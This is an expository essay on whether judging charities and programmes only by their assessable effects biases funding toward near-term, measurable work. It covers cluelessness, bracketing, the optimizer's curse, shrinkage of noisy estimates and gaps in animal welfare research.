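# Whether evaluating only assessable effects biases choices toward near-term, measurable work

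## What it means to evaluate only assessable effects

People who give to charity, fund research or run public programmes can rarely foresee all the effects of their choices. Many of them use restricted evaluation, which means comparing options only on their assessable effects, those whose direction and rough size an evaluator can estimate with some justification. An organization that ranks health charities by deaths averted per dollar does this. Critics say that the practice steers money and effort toward work that produces results soon and is easy to measure. Defenders answer that nobody can act on effects they cannot estimate.

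A standard example in the philosophical literature, from *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019), is a donor choosing between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. In 2013, it arranged for Miles Scott, a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia, to spend a day as Batman's sidekick in front of thousands of people in San Francisco. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for insecticide-treated bed nets in sub-Saharan Africa, at about $4.50 for each net bought and delivered. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saved the life of a child under five for a little under $4,500. The average cost of a wish would therefore buy more than 1,600 nets and, on GiveWell's estimate, save between one and two young children.

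On these figures the choice looks easy, and the philosopher Peter Singer treats it that way because saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen replies that this holds only if all else is equal, which it is not. A child who survives malaria grows up, eats, works and probably has children. Parents who expect their children to survive may also decide to have fewer. Some studies find that the fall in births offsets the fall in deaths, while others find that it does so only partly. Because the studies use different methods (cross-country comparisons, panel studies, natural experiments), it is hard to draw a firm conclusion from them. So the donor does not know whether nets make the future population larger or smaller.

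Knowing how bed nets affect population size would not settle much either. A larger population puts more strain on land and wildlife, but it may also produce more inventions, and on some views of ethics the existence of more people with good lives is valuable in itself. Better child health may speed up economic growth, though the evidence is mixed, and growth could raise or lower the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, based on a conservative projection of how many people could live in the future, that cutting this risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If that is anywhere near right, even a tiny effect of bed nets on the risk of extinction, in either direction, would outweigh the lives of the children they save.

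### Cluelessness

Not all unforeseen effects create this difficulty. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses someone who helps an old lady across the road. The delay shifts many other people's journeys by seconds, and so eventually changes which children they conceive and what those children go on to do. These effects do not simply cancel out. Similarly, in a random walk, where each step goes up or down by chance, the expected distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. But the helper has no more reason to expect a future dictator from helping than from not helping, so her expectations about the unforeseen effects balance exactly, and she can decide based on the effects she does foresee.

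Bed nets are different because the donor has specific reasons on both sides. Greaves says we face "complex cluelessness" when we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better, some reasons to think the same of the other act, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. An argument that the world has too many people and an argument that it has too few do not mirror each other the way the two stories about the dictator do, so there is no basis for giving them equal weight.

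Cluelessness means being unable to say whether one option's total consequences are better than, worse than or equal to another's. It goes beyond ordinary uncertainty, such as that of a gambler who does not know how a fair coin will land but can still compute which bet is better on average. To represent the clueless donor, Mogensen replaces the single set of odds with a collection of probability functions, all compatible with the evidence. He then applies the maximality rule, under which a choice is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value on every function in the collection. If the wish has the higher expected value on even one function, the donor may give to either charity.

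Mogensen admits that he cannot prove the donor's probabilities must be so widely spread, and that his argument rests largely on intuition. Long-run effects may also usually matter less than he supposes. Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, points to research on how long the effects of historical events persist. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, and half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, economists found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the places hit hardest and those hit least. Thorstad also argues that where evidence is thin, possible good and bad effects largely offset each other in expectation. These points weaken the claim that the far future dominates every decision, but they do not resolve the bed-net case. The recovery of a city's population is poor evidence about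 tiny changes in the risk of extinction, and Thorstad grants that some actions have a real chance of changing the far future by more than all their short-term effects.

### Leaving the unclear effects out

Under restricted evaluation, the donor counts the lives saved and the wish granted, ignores the other effects, and buys nets. This needs no theory as a working habit, but the claim that the donor ought to choose this way needs a good deal, because she cares about all the consequences and would be disregarding most of them.

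In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) set out a theory called bracketing, which roughly means basing a choice on the consequences one is not clueless about. Under their preferred version, one finds the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the options can still be clearly compared, and chooses what is best for those groups. They illustrate it with made-up values for three beneficiaries: the child whom nets would save, the child who would get a wish, and future people, who do badly if the world depletes its resources.

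| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future people, if resources run out | Future people, if resources last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Make-A-Wish Foundation | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose the chance of depletion is 0.3 after a gift to Make-A-Wish, but the donor can say only that it is between 0.2 and 0.8 after a gift of nets. The expected total for Make-A-Wish is 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. The expected total for nets is 60 − 150*p*, where *p* is the chance of depletion, so it could be anywhere from 30 to −60. Nets have the higher total only if *p* is below 0.36, so the donor is clueless about which total is higher. For the two children alone, nets are clearly better, 10 against 1, and adding future people to the group would make the comparison unclear again. Bracketing therefore favours nets.

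The lower limit of 0.2 is a change from the original example, where the range starts at 0.3. With the original range, nets could leave future people as well off as the wish would, or worse off, but never better off. The wish would then be clearly better for the group made up of the wishing child and future people (6 against at most 5), while nets would still be clearly better for the two children. Because the two groups favor different options, bracketing would no longer rank nets above the wish. So the method depends on the distant effects being really unclear, and a slight lean in one direction can remove its verdict. Bracketing can also rank three options in a circle, with the first above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first, a drawback that Kollin and colleagues accept and try to contain.

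They say that bracketing favours near-term over long-term work. Their reason is empirical, since the theory itself gives no extra weight to the present. They argue that we can generally tell what is good for some people in the near future but generally not for people in the far future, even when we act with the far future in mind. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals might prevent a war, or it might weaken deterrence and invite a first strike.

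In an October 2020 talk, Greaves called it understandable, but in her view wrong, to look only under the lamppost because we can't see into the darkness. She took our cluelessness about the far-future effects of bed nets as a reason to look for projects whose far-future effects are clearer, such as reducing the risk of extinction. Her disagreement with Kollin and colleagues is mostly about whether such projects exist. Mogensen also doubts that they do, because we lack good evidence that such projects achieve their aims.

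### Four properties that people run together

An effect can be assessable, measurable, near-term or testable in a randomized trial. These properties often occur together, but they are different, and critics of restricted evaluation easily confuse them. If "assessable" simply meant "near-term and measurable", restricted evaluation would favour near-term, measurable work by definition, and the question of bias would hardly be worth investigating.

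An effect is assessable if someone can now justify an estimate of its direction and rough size, even if it is far in the future. Greaves imagines a person who knows that pressing a red button will set off a nuclear explosion in two thousand years and kill millions. That person can assess the effect despite its distance. Thorstad discusses a real case, the Space Guard Survey, an American programme in which astronomers have mapped about 95% of near-earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide since the 1990s, for about $70 million. Impacts of that size happen about once in 600,000 years, but Congress could form a reasonable view of the danger without a trial, using what astronomers know about orbits and past collisions. How much value one puts on averting it depends on further assumptions about the future.

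An effect is measurable if people can observe and count it when it happens. Population size is measurable, since census takers routinely count it, but a bed-net programme's effect on future population is a leading example of an effect evaluators cannot assess, because they know neither its direction nor whether an increase would be good. Conversely, a child's delight at being Batman's sidekick for a day has no obvious unit, but most people would feel able to judge that it is real and worth less than a life.

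Some near-term effects, those that arrive within, say, a few years of the choice, are very hard to measure. When foreign charities pay for clinics, local people may press their own government less hard for health services. Greaves gives this as an example of a side effect that is not caused by the intended result. It could begin in the first year and still be difficult to detect or quantify.

An effect is testable by randomized trial if researchers can assign people or places to a programme by chance and attribute the differences in outcome to the programme. A testable effect may not yet be assessable. For example, free sanitary products seem a plausible way to keep teenage girls in school, but before researchers tested the idea, evaluators had little more than its plausibility to go on. Greaves reports that at least one study found no net effect on the time that children spent in school.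 A trial can make an effect assessable, so what evaluators can assess changes with the research that people choose to do. However important the question, though, nobody can wait a hundred years for a trial's result, as Greaves points out.

### What "bias" could mean

Critics commonly accuse evaluators who consider only assessable effects of two errors. One is the streetlight effect, in which they search where information is easy to get instead of where the answer is likely to be. The other is the McNamara fallacy, named after an American defence secretary, in which they decide by what they can count and treat what they cannot count as unimportant or absent. Both criticisms imply that restricted evaluation biases choices, but "bias" can mean several things.

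Bias can mean that the choices depart from the ranking of the options by total value. This is the most natural reading and the hardest to establish. Greaves distinguishes an act whose consequences really are better from an act whose expected consequences are better, given what the agent believes. On the first notion, there is a fact about whether nets are better than wishes, but no one can be much more than 50% confident of it. On the second, a clueless donor has no single ranking to depart from, because the probability functions that fit the evidence rank the options differently. The charge of bias therefore depends on a fact about total value that a clueless agent cannot know. It also requires the errors to lean one way. Someone who says that restricted evaluation errs toward near-term work is claiming that the omitted effects tend to favour the options that lost, and anyone who knows that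 is not wholly clueless about those effects.

Bias can also mean a departure from the ranking that a better-informed evaluator would give. People can sometimes check for this, because information improves. Greaves compares GiveWell's successive analyses of the Against Malaria Foundation. In 2012 its staff counted little beyond deaths averted among children under five. By 2020 they had added non-fatal illness, stillbirths and savings on treatment, which make bed nets look better, and losses of immunity and growing insecticide resistance among mosquitoes, which make them look worse. An early ranking would be biased in this sense if later corrections kept moving it in the same direction, but additions on both sides are not by themselves evidence of that. The standard is limited because the better-informed evaluator still does not know everything. Greaves notes that even the most complicated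 plausible analysis would leave out nearly all the effects on population over the generations.

Finally, a choice may be biased by the evaluator's own standards if it departs from what she would endorse on reflection. This kind of bias depends more on her reasons than on the state of the world. Suppose two donors both buy nets. The first has thought about the far future, accepts bracketing, and sets the unclear effects aside on principle. The second means to count everything that matters, but habitually considers only effects that already have numbers attached, and would be dismayed to learn that she had overlooked others she could have roughly estimated. Although they make the same choice, only the second donor has a bias to correct.

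## When leaving effects out changes the ranking

A donor who leaves out the effects she cannot assess may still pick the option she would have picked after counting everything, depending on how the omitted effects differ between options.

### The assessable share

Let V be the total value of an option, A the value of its assessable effects, and U the value of the effects the evaluator leaves out, so V = A + U. Restricted evaluation ranks options by A. The assessable share is s = A/V, so A = s × V.

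Ranking by A gives the right order in two situations. If U is the same for every option, each score differs from the true total by the same amount. If s is the same positive number for every option, each score is the true total multiplied by the same factor. The size of the omission does not matter in either case, so an evaluator who counts only a fifth of every option's value will still rank the options correctly.

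Restricted evaluation can rank options wrongly when their assessable shares, s, differ. Suppose a vaccination drive is worth 10 in total and has an assessable share of 0.9, while a medical research programme is worth 30 and has a share of 0.2. The drive scores 9 and the programme scores 6, so the drive ranks first even though it is worth a third as much. This happens because the shares differ by a factor of 4.5 and the values by a factor of only 3. With a share of 0.35, the programme would score 10.5 and rank first, even though the evaluator would still miss nearly two thirds of its value.

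*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies in which people listed their own objectives for an important decision and consistently omitted nearly half of those they later recognized as relevant. This is evidence that U can be large. To show that a ranking is wrong, a critic also has to show that U differs between the options.

In the GiveWell post *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky quotes a restricted evaluation of the charity Deworm the World by Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that recommends charities to donors. Deworm the World spent about 74% of its money on helping Kenya and India run deworming programmes and the rest on advocacy and other work. Crouch proposed assuming, "very implausibly", that the rest was wasted. This raised the estimated cost per disability-adjusted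 life-year (a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death) from $3.40 to $3.40/0.74, or about $4.60. That was still far better than the estimates for bed nets, so he concluded that donors could support the charity without first answering questions about its advocacy.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who also worked with Giving What We Can, defended this reasoning in a reply to the post. He wrote that if a charity spends 70% of its money on something highly effective, its overall effectiveness is at least 0.7 times the effectiveness of that work. The argument holds if the omitted effects are not harmful on balance, because A is then a lower bound on V. A lower bound can show that a charity meets a fixed standard. To show that one charity is better than another, its lower bound has to exceed the other's total, including the other's omitted effects.

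The omitted effects can also be harmful. Suppose a foreign charity's clinics have assessable benefits of 12, but they weaken local pressure on the government to provide health care, and the harm from this is worth −5. The total is 7, so the assessable share is 12/7, or about 1.7. On assessable effects alone, the clinics beat the vaccination drive by 12 to 9, although they are worth less in total, 7 against 10. If the harm were −15, the total would be −3 and restricted evaluation would recommend a programme that did more damage than good. (The share is no longer informative when V is zero or negative, but the sum A + U still works.)

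Leaving out harms can bias choices toward either near-term or long-term work. It makes clinics, whose benefits are near-term and easy to count, look better than they are. It would do the same for a long-term project such as cutting nuclear arsenals if evaluators could assess the savings but not the effect on deterrence. Evaluating only assessable effects therefore favours options whose omitted effects are worse than those of their rivals. Whether these are usually near-term options is an empirical question.

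### Picking from a large pool

Funders often choose a few projects from a large pool, and the same arithmetic shows what they would tend to select. Logarithms turn the product s × V into a sum, log A = log V + log s. Suppose log V is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of the projects are worth between 0.37 and 2.7 times the typical value. Suppose also that log s is normal with standard deviation 0.5, independent of V, and that the typical share is 0.22, so about two thirds of the shares lie between 0.14 and 0.37. These inputs are illustrative.

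The variances add, so log A has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the funded projects lead the pool by 1.755 × 1.12, or about 1.96, on the log scale. Value accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance and therefore for 1.57 of this lead. The assessable share accounts for the other 0.39. Converted back from logs, the funded projects are typically worth about 4.8 times as much as the pool's typical project, and their typical assessable share is about 0.33, compared with 0.22 for the pool. A funder who knew V would have picked projects worth 5.8 times the typical value.

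With these inputs, choosing by assessable effects alone is far better than choosing at random, and the typical choice is worth about 17% less than a fully informed funder's. Other inputs give different results.

| How the funder chooses, and how shares vary | Typical share among funded projects | Typical value, as a multiple of the pool's |
|---|---|---|
| By V, with shares independent of value | 0.22 | 5.8 |
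| By A, with shares independent of value | 0.33 | 4.8 |
| By A, with log s twice as spread out (standard deviation 1) | 0.77 | 3.5 |
| By A, with better projects easier to assess (correlation 0.5) | 0.43 | 5.3 |
| By A, with better projects harder to assess (correlation −0.5) | 0.22 | 4.6 |

When log s is twice as spread out, about one project in fifteen has a share above 1, so its omitted effects are harmful on balance. In the last row, high-value projects tend to have low shares. A high score suggests a high share, but it also suggests a high value and therefore a low share. These tendencies cancel, so the funded projects are no easier to assess than the rest of the pool, yet the funder loses more than when shares and value are independent. A critic could therefore find that funders' choices are not unusually measurable and still be right that the choices are distorted.

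The gap between 4.8 and 5.8 can arise without any mistake by the funder. If shares are independent of value and she has no clue to any project's share, a higher score is always evidence of a higher total, and ranking by A is the best she can do. The gap then exists because she lacks information about shares. It becomes avoidable if she can infer something about shares from the kind of project. If every vaccination drive had a share of 0.9 and every research programme a share of 0.2, she could divide each score by the share for its kind and recover V exactly. So she can correct the bias only if shares differ between kinds of work she can recognize, and differences between projects of the same kind do not help her.

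### Delay as a hidden discount rate

Later effects are usually harder to assess, which is one reason the assessable share differs between kinds of work. If that share is 1 for immediate effects and halves with every ten years of delay, an evaluator who counts only the assessable part gives a benefit half its weight if it arrives in ten years, an eighth if in thirty years, and less than a thousandth if in a century.

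A discount rate can change a ranking in the same way as leaving effects out. It is the annual percentage by which an analyst reduces the weight of later effects, so at a rate *r* a benefit *t* years away has a weight of 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*. At about 7% a year, the weight halves every ten years, and a benefit three times as large as an immediate one would count for less if it came more than about sixteen years later. The evaluator may never have decided that later people matter less, and may reject the idea if asked, but her choices will often be the same as if she believed it.

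The comparison is not exact, since an explicit discount rate treats all effects in the same year alike, whereas the assessable share falls by different amounts in different subjects. Evaluating only assessable effects would discount asteroid defence lightly, because orbits are predictable, and most social programmes heavily.

Part of the discount may also be justified. A new school may burn down or close, so its lessons thirty years from now are worth less in expectation than next year's. An evaluator who gives them less weight for that reason is estimating V correctly. The distortion is only the further reduction from leaving out effects she expects but cannot quantify.

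In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney compares interventions aimed at the near future with interventions aimed at the very long run, assuming that it is harder to make a predictable difference further ahead. In his models, the case for the long run looks robust if one simply maximizes expected value and accepts choices that rest on minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs. On some plausible views of the world, that case depends heavily on those tiny chances. These results concern the expected value of a long-range project, so they bear on V, but they don't show how much of that value an evaluator would leave out.

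Halving every ten years is only an illustrative assumption. In his talk *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, Tarsney said he was surprised to find no empirical studies of how prediction accuracy decays with time. Without such studies, nobody can say whether the hidden rate is closer to 2% or 20%.

### The optimizer's curse

If an evaluator tries to avoid these distortions by estimating every effect, however roughly, and choosing the option with the highest total, she makes the opposite error. Suppose there are twenty options, each truly worth 10. She estimates ten of them precisely, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and the other ten very roughly, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10. The estimates are unbiased, and each is as likely to be too low as too high.

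The highest of ten independent, normally distributed estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The highest precise estimate will therefore be about 11.5, and the highest rough one about 25. She will nearly always choose a rough one and expect two and a half times what she gets. This method favours options because they are hard to assess, whereas restricted evaluation neglects them.

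Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that an evaluator who takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect that option to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest favours options that were overestimated. A bad assumption or an arithmetic mistake can push an option to the top in the same way as sampling error.

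The disappointment grows with the number of options and shrinks as their true values move apart. With three options of equal value, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected overshoot is 0.54 and the evaluator picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the overshoot is 0.07 and she picks the best option 98% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, made after a consultant noticed a simulation error. The original gave an overshoot of only 0.22 for values one standard deviation apart, so the curse fades more slowly than they first reported.

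Choosing the option with the best estimate can be costly in practice. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, studied 5,610 highway projects for which California's Department of Transportation took bids between 2000 and 2014. The department usually accepted the lowest bid. The winning bids came to $24.88 billion and the final payments to $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion. To separate the effect of selection from a general tendency to understate costs, the researchers looked at the 131 projects with a single bidder, where there was no selection among bids. They attributed about 24% of the overrun to general understatement and about 67% to selection, and left 9% unexplained. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0 to 45% for understatement and 49 to 82% for selection, and they depend on the assumption that single bids err in the same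 way as competing ones.

An evaluator can overestimate an option and still be right to choose it. In the example of the twenty options, she loses nothing by her choice, since all of them are worth 10. A statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that although the estimate for the chosen option is too optimistic, the choice itself may be perfectly good. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the options come from the same pool, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

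Choosing the option with the highest estimate can go wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give an example with two groups of ten options, whose true values all average zero. In the first group, the true values have a standard deviation of 4 and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1. In the second, the true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 10. The best option is probably in the first group, but the highest estimate usually belongs to an option in the second. On these numbers, the option with the highest estimate in the second group has an average true value of only about 0.15, compared with about 6 in the first.

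They also suppose that the accurate estimates are too high by 2 on average and the noisy ones by 0.1. Correcting for these average errors lowers the accurate estimates more, so the noisy options are chosen more often and the average true value of the chosen option falls by about 0.4. To choose well, the evaluator has to allow for the noise as well as the average error.

### Shrinkage

Karnofsky argues for such an allowance in his post. He objects to multiplying several guesses together and treating the result as a charity's expected value, without regard to how reliable it is. He writes that someone who did this would let a child drown to save a $1,000 suit, on a wild guess that the money could save two lives through medical research. Charities would also have little reason to publish details of their work, because the details might show that the estimate was too high. Coverage Critic (2019)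 notes that Karnofsky does not mention the optimizer's curse, but his remedy is much the same as Smith and Winkler's.

The remedy is shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate toward a prior expectation, more strongly the noisier it is. In the simplest case, errors are normally distributed and so are the true values of options of the same kind. Let *m* be the average true value of the kind, σ the standard deviation of its true values, and τ the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. Once the evaluator has removed any known bias from the raw estimate, the adjusted estimate is

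adjusted estimate = (1 − *w*) × *m* + *w* × raw estimate, where *w* = σ²/(σ² + τ²).

If τ is small relative to σ, *w* is close to 1 and the estimate barely changes. As τ grows, *w* approaches 0 and the adjusted estimate approaches the average for that kind of option. In the example of the twenty options, suppose the evaluator believes that such options average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. For the rough estimate of about 25, *w* is 4/104, and the adjusted figure is 10.6. For the precise estimate of 11.5, *w* is 4/5, and the adjusted figure is 11.2, so she now chooses the precise option. If her beliefs about the pool are right, choosing by adjusted estimates removes the expected disappointment entirely, a result that Smith and Winkler proved and Vilkkumaa and Liesiö generalized.

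Karnofsky illustrates the idea with BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. The same formula would rank a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars above one with three reviews averaging 5, as most diners would.

Karnofsky considers a claim whose error is as large as the claim itself. Suppose value is measured in units where the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates an action's value at X with an error whose standard deviation is also X. Shrinking the estimate toward the prior gives X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 becomes about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 becomes about 0.001, so the more extravagant claim counts for less. Someone who instead assumed a 99.99% chance that the claim of 1,000 was entirely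 wrong would still value the action at 0.1, a hundred times too high by this standard. He concludes that rough downward adjustments like this, which may seem very cautious, are often much too small.

Ord agreed that evaluators should adjust estimates toward a prior, but replied that for extreme claims the right distribution is neither normal nor log-normal. Even in global health, the log-normal distribution doesn't fit at either end, since some interventions do net harm and others save as much money as they cost. A normal prior assigns almost no probability to extremely good options. If they are merely rare, a large claim should get more weight than X/(X² + 1).

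The width of the prior also matters a great deal. David Barry, another reader who replied to the post, assumed that an estimate of about $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease came from the best 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, the typical charity in that field saves a life for about $4,500, compared with about $260 if they span only a factor of 10.

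Some organizations can estimate the prior from data. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta, describe a method for the company's online experiments in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. They shrink each result toward a prior learned from data, by an amount that depends on the experiment, and report less bias than with existing methods. Charity evaluators have no comparable data. Karnofsky points out that nobody knows whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general, and that nobody has the averages for any of these groups. He therefore prefers to adjust by judgement.

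The best adjustment also depends on the evaluator's goal. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, shows that one correction is best for accurately estimating the winning option's effect and another for minimizing regret. A charity that wants to tell donors what their money will achieve may need a different correction from one that only wants to avoid backing the wrong programme.

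### Omission as a prior of zero

Shrinkage shows precisely what an evaluator assumes when she leaves an effect out. In the earlier example, the vaccination drive has an assessable value of 9 and the research programme has 6. Suppose she roughly estimates the research's omitted effects at 24, with an error standard deviation of 30. If she expects such effects to average zero, with a standard deviation of 10, then *w* is 100/(100 + 900), or 0.1. The estimate of 24 counts as 2.4, which brings the research programme's total to 8.4. That is still below the vaccination drive's 9, even before she counts anything for the drive's own omitted effects.

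If the error is 100 instead of 30, the 24 counts as about 0.24. As the error grows without limit, *w* approaches zero and the adjusted estimate of U approaches the prior mean, *m*. If *m* is zero, the omitted effects then drop out of the calculation. Restricted evaluation is therefore the limit of shrinkage when the prior mean is zero and the estimates of U carry no information.

Counting omitted effects as zero does not change the ranking if the error is the same for every option. If the omitted effects of vaccination drives and research programmes both average 5, the totals are 14 and 11, and vaccination still ranks first. Research ranks first only if its omitted effects are better on average than those of vaccination by more than 3, the gap between the assessable values. When omitted effects differ on average between kinds of option by enough to reverse the ranking, a funder who adds an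 allowance for each kind of work will do better than one who adds none.

The same result limits what a critic can infer from uncertainty. Nobody can estimate the long-run effects of research, which is a reason to shrink any particular estimate of them but does not show that their average is above zero. Showing that would take evidence about research programmes in general, such as a record that late benefits exceeded early ones by more in past research programmes than in vaccination drives. If the omitted harms outweigh the omitted benefits, the average is negative, and the allowance for omitted effects should count against the programme.

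The spread of true values matters as well as the average. If the omitted effects of research programmes have a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10, still around an average of zero, then *w* is 0.5 and the estimate of 24 counts as 12. The research programme's total becomes 18, twice the vaccination drive's assessable value. A defender of speculative work can therefore accept Karnofsky's account of shrinkage and still argue that evaluators shrink too much where a few projects succeed enormously and most fail. This argument works only if the rough estimates carry some information. If they carry none, *w* is zero however wide the spread, and evaluators have only the averages to go on.

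All of this assumes that the evaluator can put a number on *m*. A clueless evaluator has only a range, which may run from well below zero to well above it. A prior mean of exactly zero would be a definite belief about omitted effects, and she has no more evidence for it than for 5 or −5.

Two evaluators may thus leave out the same effects for different reasons. One expects them to average zero, as Thorstad's argument that possible good and bad effects largely offset each other would suggest. The other accepts bracketing and cannot say what they average. Evidence that the omitted effects of research average 2 would raise the first evaluator's estimate of research's total from 6 to 8, which is below 9, so she would still fund vaccination. The second evaluator could now assess those effects, so she would have to add them to A.

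## Whether past research decides what counts as assessable

Under bracketing, an evaluator has to count an effect as soon as someone makes it assessable, so what she funds depends on what researchers have already studied. She can answer the charge of bias by appealing to the evidence she has when she chooses, but a critic can accept that defence and still object to how the evidence came about.

### The no-bias defence

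The defence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A choice departs from the correct ranking only if there is a ranking by total value that the evaluator could justify.
2. Unless the assessable effects are large enough to settle the matter alone, justifying such a ranking takes a justified comparison of the omitted effects.
3. Nobody can justify such a comparison, either with numbers or with an informal best guess.
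4. So the evaluator misses no correct ranking, and setting the omitted effects aside is not a bias.

In premise 1, "correct" means supported by the evidence, so choosing an option that later turns out worse was not an error if nothing she knew suggested it would. The exception in premise 2 applies when one option is so far ahead on assessable effects that the omitted effects could not change which option is better.

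Premise 3 is the most contested. Its main defender is Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk and a co-author of the bracketing paper. Tremlett and Aldred (2026) summarize his argument in *Announcing*, their call for entries to an essay competition about his work. In their account, he argues that we are justified in preferring one act to another only if it has the higher expected value, broadly understood, and that seeming good by a rule of thumb is not enough. He adds that we should not express the value of acts as precise numbers, and that we should not force ourselves to make a best guess where our understanding is too coarse. He thinks our understanding of an act's total consequences is that coarse, whether we model them formally or reason informally.

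In a comment on the announcement, a reader called Arepo objected that precise probabilities have a good record in short-term decisions and that no principled line separates these from long-term ones. Arepo was also happy to assign zero value to effects that nobody can assess. DiGiovanni replied that picking one precise probability over many others is arbitrary when nothing favours it. He also holds that not knowing whether the omitted effects are good or bad overall is no reason to think they balance exactly, since becoming aware of one new consequence would break the balance.

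If DiGiovanni is right, the critic can't say that the evaluator missed a ranking of acts by their total consequences, but the evaluator can't appeal to such a ranking either. He concludes that impartial concern for all consequences gives no reason to prefer any act to any other, so it gives no reason to prefer bed nets to wishes. To justify preferring the nets, she needs bracketing, which its proponents present as a separate standard of choice, not as a way of approximating the highest total. Premises 1 to 3 imply that she missed no ranking, but not that she should choose by the effects that remain.

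### Is the limit fixed?

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a reply to DiGiovanni, separates two easily confused claims: that a question is hard, and that nobody could realistically form a reasonable judgement about it, however carefully they investigated. The essay calls it premature to settle on the second, stronger claim in advance.

The no-bias defence doesn't need the stronger claim, because premise 3 may be true of today's evidence but false of the evidence in ten years. Without that claim, the defence still covers the evaluator's choice today, but it leaves open whether she, or the funders before her, should have paid to find out more.

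More research can also make an effect harder to assess. A contributor to *AMA*, an online question session with DiGiovanni, gave the small animal replacement problem as an example. People who give up beef may eat chicken or fish instead, and many more of these animals die to produce the same amount of meat. The contributor guessed that many people who care about animals thought eating less beef was clearly good until they heard this argument, and then thought it was clearly bad. If one new consideration can reverse a verdict, others may reverse current verdicts. *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare* (DiGiovanni, 2025) suggests that we may be clueless about even the near-term effects of many animal welfare programmes.

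So the range of assessable effects changes, and it can grow or shrink. This matters for the charge of bias if something other than the difficulty of the questions determines that range.

### The epistemic audit

Ben St makes that argument in *From Cluelessness to Action*, written for the Effective Altruism Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026. He accepts DiGiovanni's diagnosis and finds bracketing promising, but objects that it treats the available evidence as neutral. Before any bracketing, he wants an "epistemic audit" to separate genuine indeterminacy, where careful investigation has failed to justify a comparison, from structured ignorance, where nobody asked the question, funding was unavailable, access was restricted, or prevailing assumptions discouraged researchers. He thinks an evaluator should bracket only the uncertainty that remains after reasonable investigation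 and treat the rest as a reason to investigate.

His example is decapods, which include crabs, lobsters and shrimp. He cites substantial evidence that many of them can feel pain and that boiling them alive causes severe suffering, so the benefit of stunning them before slaughter seems well supported. The effects of stunning on markets, public acceptance of the industry and ecosystems are uncertain, so ordinary bracketing would set them aside and recommend stunning. The audit adds the question of why we know about stunning and not about something else. Researchers have compared ways to stun decapods, but have studied storage, transport and alternative ways of producing them much less, and the harms there may be greater. Ben St would still support stunning, but he would also pay for research on the neglected questions and revise the brackets as results came in.

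The evidence on stunning is weaker than the example suggests. matthes (2026), in *animal welfare has an evidence problem*, considers the data on electrical stunning of shrimp too thin for a confident verdict and wants donors to fund research before charities expand the practice. A commenter replies that working on farms is part of the research, because it reveals practical problems that the next round of studies has to address. The commenter cites a field visit in April 2026 in which researchers compared electrical stunning with ice slurry on an Indian farm.

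The audit sorts questions by why nobody has answered them, but the evaluator needs to know whether anyone could. An unfunded question may turn out to be unanswerable even with funding, and there is no agreement on how much work counts as a "reasonable investigation." Showing that funding decisions caused the ignorance also doesn't show whether the missing effects are positive or negative.

### Which questions researchers study

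Ben St relies on work by Mandel and colleagues (2026) on "pragmatism bias" in animal welfare science. He reports that commercial feasibility, funding structures, regulatory priorities and practical constraints systematically shape what the field studies. Researchers therefore concentrate on small improvements to existing farming systems, easily measured outcomes and commercially valuable species. They pay much less attention to whether animals flourish and to alternatives to current systems.

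Other researchers in the field describe similar pressures. Notes from an October meeting of AWRN (2022), a British network of animal welfare researchers, list "limited commercial value" among the obstacles to assessing the welfare of zoo animals, along with the huge diversity of species and the lack of validated tools. In *Undergraduate student attitudes towards animal welfare science*, a group of animal welfare scientists call the topics they consider worthy of research "societally dictated and culturally determined", and say the same of any science. These insiders' statements about their own work make the bias plausible but don't measure it, and some of the obstacles on the zoo list would remain even if money were plentiful.

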